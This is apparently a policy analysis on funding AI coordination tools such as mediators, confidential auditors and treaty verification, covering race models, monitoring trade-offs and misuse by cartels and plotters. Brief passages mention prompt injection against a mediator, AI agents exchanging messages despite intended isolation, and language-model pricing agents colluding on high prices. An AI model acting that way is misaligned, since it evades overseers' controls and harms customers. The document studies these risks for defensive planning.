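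A high *μ* means that capability mostly decides the race, and a low *μ* means that cutting corners does. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these levels of safety in equilibrium, each capped at 1:

- if no team knows any capability, even its own: *μ*/(2*e*)
- if each team knows only its own capability *x*: *x*/(1 + *e*)
- if both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*: *Δ*/*e* for the leader

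With maximum enmity and public capabilities, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
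|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could say that developers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their progress constantly, so the question is whether it is safer for them to keep their capabilities private or make them public. That depends on the race. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that the winner is weak, which can happen only if every team is weak, whereas when capabilities are public, the danger is a close race. Both become less likely as capability matters more (a higher *μ*). With two teams, doubling a high *μ* roughly halves the chance of a close race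 but quarters the chance that both teams are weak, so private knowledge becomes safer. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is fairly low and capability matters less, as in the third row.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *g*, its chance of winning is

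1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and over 99% when *m* is 50. Public knowledge turns out to be riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Below that, a state that cuts corners gains too little to justify the risk, even in a close race.

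Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so public knowledge of the missile counts would have calmed this race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the American programme, which had been running late, became urgent. These cases were chosen to show how the model works, so they don't test it.

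Both models have two limits when applied to coordination tools. They assume the parties always have equal knowledge, so they don't cover a state that can see its rival while staying hidden. That knowledge is also only about capability, so no team can see how much safety its rival has chosen and respond to it, as a verification tool would allow. The results are therefore a reason for caution about tools that reveal how close a race is, but much less so about tools that confirm a rival is holding back. For this reason, a good inspection system would show whether a rival is complying without revealing how much progress it has made.

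### When monitoring gives away too much

Inspectors usually see more than they came to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. An agreement has to make the first state transparent enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but keep it secure enough that the second wouldn't use what it learns to attack or outbuild it.

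An invented example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone sees the new weapons, and let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. If future gains count as much as present ones, the agreement deters cheating when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *T*.

*S* is the total gain from the agreement, which is the most a cheat can lose, and *T* is the expected gain from trying to cheat. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *T* is 4, monitoring must catch at least a third of attempts. Spies who catch 20% aren't enough, so the watcher needs inspectors. Suppose inspections that catch more than half of attempts would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. The two states can then agree on any level between a third and a half. If inspections that catch more than 25% would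 reveal that much, the states can't agree, though both would gain from an agreement that each side kept.

Coe and Vaynman identify two conditions that remove the conflict. If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. And if a state's own satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, it doesn't need inspectors. Better one-sided intelligence can therefore make more agreements possible. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces.

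The model optimistically assumes that monitoring costs nothing, never accuses an innocent state, and works to a standard that both sides know. False alarms or doubts about the tool would make agreement harder.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when the side doing the monitoring is much stronger than the side being monitored. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, the inspections never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

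Unequal AI could make this conflict worse, because a state with better AI learns more from the same data. Vaynman judged in 2021 that small satellites would make arms agreements more likely and AI would make them less likely. A state that lets in a simple camera knows what the camera can see. With an AI system, the state can't be sure which harmless-looking details the other side will combine to uncover a secret, and the other side may be unwilling to explain how its system works. The assessment is five years old and doesn't cover a confidential auditor, which was designed to solve this problem. But a state would still have to trust the auditor to reveal only the agreed answers.

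Daley shows how hard it could be to verify compliance at AI data centres without revealing other information. Even a series of short statements about chip use might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, or how quickly a country could gather its computing power for an emergency. A rival could also store the statements and analyse them again later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what information leaves the data centre. He acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether any system can do this against a determined state.

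### How large the gaps are now

Three kinds of restriction give a rough idea of how much better one country's coordination tools are than another's. No general ranking of AI models shows this.

The first is the delay before a capability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a party six months behind, for example, has models that can complete tasks about a third as long. As with tools that run on older models by choice, this delay would matter much more for detecting forged records than for drafting compromises.

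Developers also withhold abilities from models they have already released. Only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This limits attacks, but it also lets a few organisations search an AI mediator or auditor for security flaws that others can't find. A government outside that group would have good reason to distrust a tool that its rival had tested with such a model.

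Export controls create another gap, in computing power. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes American controls on advanced chips as explicitly designed to protect an American lead in AI. A country with fewer chips can still run a mediator or a forecaster, since using a model takes far less computing power than training one. It will struggle more to run thousands of simulated negotiations or train its own delegate. The controls may also push a country to design its own chips, which an inspection scheme built around Nvidia's security features wouldn't cover.

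The gap in forecasting is probably the easiest to close, since one person has already built a competition-winning system cheaply. The gap in intelligence analysis is likely to be the hardest, because analysis depends on satellites, secret sources and years of stored data as well as on AI.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Rivals could build verification tools together. Bucknall and colleagues examine four dangers of joint research on AI safety: it could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared equipment. They judge that research on verification methods and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon is riskier because the tests draw on national-security secrets. They don't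 try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the paper is a better guide to what rivals could safely work on than to what would help them most.

States have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for its coded weapon locks with the Soviet Union. The United States benefited from a lower risk of accidental launch, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The two countries later jointly tested methods for verifying nuclear limits. Researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, though their governments had done far less together on AI when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

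Joint work may be slow. An international group of scientists spent two decades on methods later used in the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley suggests short rounds of testing instead, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. This would help more with the timing problem, since rivals could compare methods before their governments had agreed on any limits.

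A leading state could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. When the rewards of leading are high, though, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A leader that offers the deal too early or too late may therefore fail to prevent a race.

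Open-source tools give everyone the same starting point and let each side search the code for back doors. According to Vaynman's analysis, states agree on monitoring more easily when both understand the technology well, even if it is outdated. A weaker state might therefore prefer an inspection tool built on an older open-weight model to a better tool that only its rival can examine. But a cheat can practise evading the tool on its own copy, as it could with a confidential auditor. Open code also does not equalise computing power or access to secret data.

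If both governments use the same mediator, neither has to rely on its own delegate to find good terms. But each would still decide what to tell the mediator, and a government with a stronger private delegate could use it to work out which half-truths would get it better terms. Giving both sides the same model as a delegate would remove more of the gap. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although the items differed. Governments could not easily enforce a rule that both sides use the same model, since nobody can stop a ministry from consulting a better one in private.

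Staged release, in which a developer gives a tool to a few users first and to others later, helps find faults before they do much damage. It can also give the first users an advantage that worries their rivals. The problem is small for a tool that needs both sides, because early users gain nothing until the others join. With a delegate or an intelligence tool, early users have an advantage until the next stage, and governments left out may hurry to make threats or binding commitments before their rivals can bargain better. A developer could reduce this pressure by announcing the date of the next stage and leaving a copy with a neutral body that would release it on that date. For verification tools, it is simplest to give both sides the same version on the same day.

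### When unequal access is dangerous

Unequal access to these tools does the most harm when the side with better tools would rather win than share a safe outcome, and its rival knows this. The rival then sees every improvement in the other side's monitoring as preparation for exploiting its own restraint, so it hides more, admits fewer inspectors and stays out of agreements that might have protected both sides.

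Close races are more dangerous when a small lead is decisive, because a tool that shows how close a rival is also shows how much could be gained by being slightly less cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Secretly helping such a laggard catch up could therefore increase the danger, even if the aim was fairness. That is a reason to share tools for checking that others are showing restraint, and to be more careful with tools that also speed up research.

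A gap in capabilities may be more dangerous just before it opens than after. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states expect advanced AI to bring decisive power, they have an incentive to go to war before a rival gets it. A coordination tool alone is unlikely to seem that threatening, but an AI system that could locate all of a rival's hidden missiles might, even if its builders meant it for verifying a treaty.

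Unequal access does little harm when the side with better tools prefers joint restraint and can show it, for instance by telling its rival what it can see and accepting inspections itself. Unequal access can even help, since one side's satellites may be enough to support an agreement without inspectors. Most governments can't prove what they prefer, so a rival will judge them by what they give up. A state that offers to let a rival examine its inspection tool, and to have the tool used on its own data centres, gives better evidence of its intentions than one that only promises to use the tool fairly.

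## Choosing which versions to fund and how to speed them up

The same negotiation software could help 20 governments agree on AI limits or three companies fix prices. For this reason, Forethought focused its 2026 sketches on defence-favoured versions, which help open cooperation more than they help cartels or plotters, and called generic acceleration of coordination technology "somewhat fraught". Forethought wasn't yet confident about which versions were best and hadn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. A funder therefore has to screen each project for harm before deciding how to speed it up.

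### Cartels

A cartel has much the same problem as a treaty, because each member gains by breaking the agreement in secret. Suppose two firms each earn £10 million a month at a fixed price. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns £15 million that month. If the other firm finds out, they compete for the next month and earn £4 million each. A firm that cheats therefore gains £5 million but loses £6 million if it is caught, so the cartel holds only if each firm expects more than five sixths of secret price cuts to be discovered.

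Two firms in a cartel that guess from their own sales figures might catch half of each other's violations. A confidential auditor that could read both firms' records might catch nearly all of them and then delete the data, leaving little for a competition regulator to find. The same accuracy would sustain either a treaty or this cartel, so a tool isn't defence-favoured just because it works well.

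Pricing software can also collude without any such tool. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices. Small wording changes in the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

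These were simulations, and real markets have more firms, changing costs and regulators. But the results suggest that neither banning messages between agents nor leaving collusion out of their instructions would rule it out. A funder could instead pay for a test that puts negotiating agents in a simulated market and measures whether customers pay more than they would under competition.

### Coups

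A plot needs secrecy as well as agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 5% chance of giving the plot away. Ten plotters then have about a 60% chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰), but 50 have only an 8% chance. If an AI system picked out reliable allies and handled their talks confidentially, it might cut each member's chance of giving the plot away to 1%, and 50 plotters would then also have about a 60% chance of staying secret. In general, secrecy tools help most with conspiracies that were previously too large to hide.

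Resistance to a coup usually depends on people resisting openly, because soldiers and officials are more willing to refuse an order if they know that many others will refuse too. A tool therefore favours the defenders if it helps a large group find its common position in public, and the plotters if it helps a few people do so in private. This argument is based on how coups work rather than on cases in which plotters used such tools.

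The two uses can be hard to separate. In "background networking", one of Forethought's designs, AI helpers would learn what each person wants and search for others who want the same thing. Forethought observes that small groups with clear interests already find each other fairly easily, so the tool could do more for people who are scattered. But it needs sensitive data about what people want. If that data is widely available, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, and if it is completely private, criminals can use the system to recruit. Forethought doesn't know how best to resolve this.

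### Attacks on the tool itself

People will probably attack an AI mediator that several governments rely on, just as one competitor in the large negotiation tournament used prompt injection. AI agents might also misbehave on their own. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Designers of a mediation system therefore can't assume that the parties' AI delegates will communicate only through the mediator.

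An AI facilitator can also bias a result without having been attacked. *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a workshop on AI and democracy, mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people around the world. Some participants cautioned that this gave the AI real power over the result, because it chose what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers. Survey evidence presented at the workshop suggested that people trust AI more than their political and religious leaders, but don't trust AI companies. If so, people may accept an AI facilitator's summary too easily, and funders should care a good deal about who runs the system.

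Forged evidence raises a similar worry for the confidential auditor. A Forethought author replied that a mature auditor would have to inspect the world directly, perhaps with camera-carrying robots, because a fake world is much harder to keep consistent than a fake archive. The critic answered that many agreements depend on questions cameras can't settle, such as whether a series of actions counts as compliance or evasion, and that an auditor might end up endorsing stories that are merely plausible. The author accepted that the auditor was not mainly intended for these cases. A funder could therefore start with agreements about observable facts, since an auditor can count the chips in a hall more reliably than it can judge whether a developer acted in good faith.

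### Would the tools come anyway?

Forethought still wants people to build these tools. It argues that better coordination would make AI development safer and help the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. It thinks some versions, such as facilitation done in the open, are unlikely to do much harm. It expects coordination tools to be so useful that somebody will develop them whatever careful funders do. An early and careful project could then influence which versions spread, how seriously people take the harms and how soon access widens.

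The last argument fits badly with the claim that markets leave gaps. Funding a tool that is coming soon anyway adds little misuse but also little benefit, while funding one that the market would leave unbuilt for years brings forward both. The argument therefore works best for negotiation tools, which companies are already building and a funder could steer. It works less well for the confidential auditor, because there may be nobody else about to build a version that rivals would trust.

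### Questions to ask before funding

The harms above suggest five questions about a proposed tool.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: what can outsiders see? | They can inspect the code and find out who is using the tool, and for what | The tool hides even the existence of an agreement |
| Breadth of access: who can use it? | All the affected parties, at a price they can afford | A few rich or well-connected users |
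| Confidentiality: what stays secret, and from whom? | Named trade or military secrets, from rivals | The whole deal, from regulators and the people it affects |
| Reversibility: can the parties change their minds? | The agreement lapses unless they renew it | The tool carries out threats or promises that nobody can cancel |
| Human appeal: who can challenge the AI? | Anyone it judges can add evidence and ask for a person to decide | Its decisions take effect automatically and are final |

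Openness and confidentiality conflict, but a public register could provide much of both. Two AI developers might use an AI auditor to confirm that neither had exceeded a training limit. The register would list their names and the question, while the auditor kept their records secret. Two firms that wanted to fix prices would have to register a question about each other's prices, so the regulator would know where to look. However, people who wanted to collude could avoid the register by running their own copy of an open-source auditor. The register would therefore be most useful where the parties need something only the official operator can give, such as a certificate that a court or a treaty body will accept.

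Broad access matters most for tools that find weaknesses. Forethought proposes "charter tech", which would analyse an organisation's rules and predict how somebody might exploit them. The same analysis would help members close a loophole or help a faction use it to seize control. If only the faction has the tool, the other members may not find the loophole in time to close it.

Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration offers a workable model for appeals to humans. Either party could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have the system reconsider the case in greater depth. A larger fee would bring in human auditors, and the parties could go to court as a last resort. People would also check a sample of decisions that nobody had appealed. The fees would discourage pointless appeals, but a funder should make sure that poorer parties can afford them.

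Another sketch would do well on most of these questions. In it, an AI system would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report any mismatch to an oversight body, without exposing the records. Forethought gives the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. People would review the most serious findings, and the institution could answer an accusation by supplying more data.

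### Four ways to speed up a tool

Projects that pass the screening may be slow for different reasons, and funding the wrong input won't speed them up. Forethought describes four levers for speeding up an application. The table matches each lever to the bottleneck it removes, and the last column gives rough judgements.

| Lever | Bottleneck it removes | Example | How soon the work goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
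| Task data and evaluations | AI does the task badly, or nobody can tell how well it does it | A mixture of real and forged company archives for testing auditors | Years for records of real cases, perhaps a year for a test that new models soon pass |
| Scaffolding, the software built around a model | A capable model fails to use its abilities reliably | A program that makes a delegate check each offer against its instructions | Months, often at the next model release |
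| Computing power | The tool works but is too expensive to run or improve | A reserved share of a developer's chips for treaty simulations | At once when the money runs out, unless someone has made a lasting commitment |
| Barriers outside AI | People can't or won't use a tool that works | A law that lets courts enforce an AI arbitrator's decision | Slowest for law and trust, faster for interfaces |

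Evaluations can speed up a whole field. An AI system can practise against an automatic score, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself, and developers like to compete on public benchmarks. Forethought suggests that a prize for a better benchmark may achieve more than paying people to collect data. Researchers can also start without anyone's permission by using archives that are already public, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. They could ask an AI auditor which of Enron's public claims were contradicted by its internal records, then compare the answers with what investigators later established.

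A public test of forged archives would also help forgers practise. The test's owners could publish some examples and keep the rest secret, replacing them as AI gets better at forgery. This costs more than publishing a dataset once, so a grant for an evaluation should cover several years of upkeep.

Scaffolding is the easiest work to waste money on. Forethought thinks it can still be worthwhile if it improves a tool at a crucial time or helps produce data that later systems can use. A prototype also costs little now that AI writes much of the code. One person who worked on the sketches said the team had built no prototypes, partly because a simple one mostly tests whether current models are already good enough. A funder can spend a few thousand pounds on that test and save the larger grant for faults that a better model is unlikely to fix.

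Foundations have little computing power, so their main influence is over the companies and governments that have it. As AI takes over more research, whoever allocates the chips will increasingly decide which applications improve. The computing power for facilitation, negotiation and arbitration could also be expensive at scale, and Forethought expects wealthy users to gain most by default. A public fund that paid these costs for poorer governments would widen access without any new technology.

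For tools that rivals must share, the barriers outside AI are probably the most important, because they account for much of the delay in adoption. Work on them could produce an agreed test plan, a trusted operator and a treaty clause defining what an auditor's report means. This work is slow, but new models don't make it obsolete, so a funder could begin while the software is still poor.

### What funders are already paying for

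Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a three-track, £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences (*Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, 2026).

- **Arena.** Teams will enter AI agents in open competitions. ARIA set aside an initial £8 million for prizes, including £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season.
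- **Tooling.** Teams build open-source agents and components that turn a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, design a protocol to carry it out and report on what happened. Grants range from £200,000 to £2 million.
- **Fundamental Research.** Researchers look for mathematical guarantees to replace confidence based only on tests. ARIA planned three research centres and between four and 12 other teams.

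ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the Arena, a planned physical site in Britain where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run these organisations well, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The red teams are needed because most negotiation experiments have had no skilled attacker with a reason to win.

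ARIA will score agents mainly on how well they complete a task and keep to their security policy. It also plans to measure cost and how well agents cope with different challenges. None of these scores measures harm to outsiders, so two agents that secretly fixed prices could do well on all of them. ARIA could fix this cheaply by adding customers to some challenges and taking points off agents that overcharge them.

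The Arena is running late, and ARIA now says it will launch in early 2027. In February 2026, ARIA expected it to be live by the last quarter of that year, and later, in its call for a builder, planned a launch in the third quarter. The contract to design and build the Arena is worth up to £10 million over up to three years, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. A delay of three to six months is normal for an ambitious project, but it is as long as the speed-up many funders hope to buy.

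The research has started. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and two theory teams. One tooling project tests how well AI agents can audit cryptographic protocols, and another designs protocols for agents to interact. One theory team is studying "self-proving" models, which would learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. The Arena hasn't opened, so nobody yet knows how well the tools resist attack there.

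Before the main programme, ARIA budgeted £200,000 for about ten exploratory projects (ARIA 2025). It eventually ran 14, between December 2025 and February 2026, and the leaders of three went on to lead projects in the main programme. Small grants let a funder see how people work before giving them more, and these cost less than half a percent of the programme's budget.

ARIA now accepts tooling and research proposals all year and reviews them each quarter. The first round closes on 31 October 2026, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA plans a separate call for adoption work in mid-2027. Starting adoption work after tooling is sensible for commercial agents, which companies can adopt quickly once they work, but it would be late for tools between rival states, where adoption is the slowest part.

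The Future of Life Foundation took a faster and cheaper approach. Its *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and paid each fellow between $25,000 and $50,000 to build a pilot tool for coordination or for understanding complex situations. Fellows could present their work to funders at the end. Forethought later reported that several projects were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. This suggests that the fellowship was a reasonable way to find people and ideas, though a harder test is whether any of the tools changed an important decision.

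Neither programme concentrates on treaty verification, but the "Designated Verification Project" that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would. She considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence, without taking a position on whether it should. The verification project would develop ways to check international limits on AI, explore controls built into chips and work with other countries on standards. This fits a wider aim of her plan, to keep open the option of abandoning a race if the government can't run it safely.

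A rival might distrust verification technology built inside the project it was racing against. A foundation or a neutral government could pay for much of the work now, without waiting for the US government to take over AI development, and invite engineers from several countries to take part from the start.

### Dividing £10 million

Suppose a funder has £10 million and three proposals that cost £5 million each. The first would test confidential auditors on forged archives and run trials with two rival developers. The second would build a shared record of how well each side's forecasting models perform. The third would develop an AI mediator for talks between companies and, later, governments. The figures below are illustrative.

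The funder scores each proposal as

score = (gain × neglect) − misuse.

- *Gain* is how many percentage points the project would add to the chance of its tool arriving before the danger, if nobody else did the work.
- *Neglect* is the share of that gain that the market wouldn't supply anyway.
- *Misuse* is the harm the project would add, on a scale where one point cancels one point of gain.

The funder calculates the gains using the timing method described earlier, with a standard deviation of 12 months, and assumes that each tool would be six months late without the funding. The funding would bring the auditor and the mediator six months sooner, but the forecasting record only three months sooner, because its questions take time to resolve. The funder also assumes that all three tools would be equally valuable if they arrived in time.

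| Proposal | Gain | Neglect | Misuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential auditor | 19 | 0.8 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Shared forecasting record | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 7.1 |
| AI mediator | 19 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 |

On these figures, the funder should support the auditor and the forecasting record. Funding would speed up the mediator as much as the auditor, but companies would probably build most of the mediator anyway. Requiring a public register of its users might cut the mediator's misuse figure from 3 to 1. That would raise its score to 4.7, which is still too low to displace the auditor or the forecasting record.

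If the auditor would otherwise be 24 months late instead of six, a six-month speed-up raises its chance of arriving in time only from 2.3% to 6.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. Its score falls to 4.4 × 0.8 − 3, or about 0.5, which moves it from first place to last. The money should then go to the forecasting record and the mediator instead. The auditor falls behind the mediator once its expected delay passes about 20 months, so the funder mainly needs to know whether the delay is likely to be longer or shorter than that.

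If the two delays are equally likely and every month of waiting takes a month off the speed-up, funding the auditor immediately gives an average score of about 6, while first spending three months finding out which delay to expect gives about 2. After that wait, the auditor's score would be 4.2 in the better case, and neither it nor the mediator would be worth funding in the worse one. The funder would do better still to start with £1 million of the auditor's money, use the early trials to estimate the delay, and then decide what to do with the remaining £4 million.

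The misuse figures are the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured them. The auditor's misuse score would have to rise from 3 to more than 12.5 before the mediator ranked above the auditor. A funder who thinks a confidential auditor could help a coup succeed might well choose a number that high, and should then fund a version with a public register or leave the auditor out.

### When to stop

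Before a project begins, the funder should write down which signs would justify stopping or changing it, because people who have spent years on a tool will find reasons to continue.

- **A company offers a good enough version.** It should pass the same security tests and the same five questions. The funder can then spend its money on access for those who can't pay.
- **A new model does as well without the scaffolding.** Researchers can check this within days of each release. They should keep the data and evaluations and drop the software.
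- **Red teams keep extracting secrets.** As with chip inspections, 300 independent attempts without a leak would be fairly good evidence that the leak rate is below 1%. If the tool still leaks after two rounds of repairs, it isn't ready for a trial with real secrets.
- **No rival will examine it.** If a verification project has found no partner from the other side after a year, better software probably won't solve its problem.
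- **The wrong people want it.** Requests to remove the register, the appeals or the regulator's access are a warning, especially if they come from the largest customers.
- **The dates have moved.** The funder should repeat the timing estimate at least twice a year and stop if the tool would now come far too late to help.

Once a team has published its code, ending its funding won't stop anyone from using the tool, including the cartels and plotters that the screening was meant to exclude. The funder should therefore decide separately whether to publish the code, after the red team has reported, and include people from outside the project in that decision.
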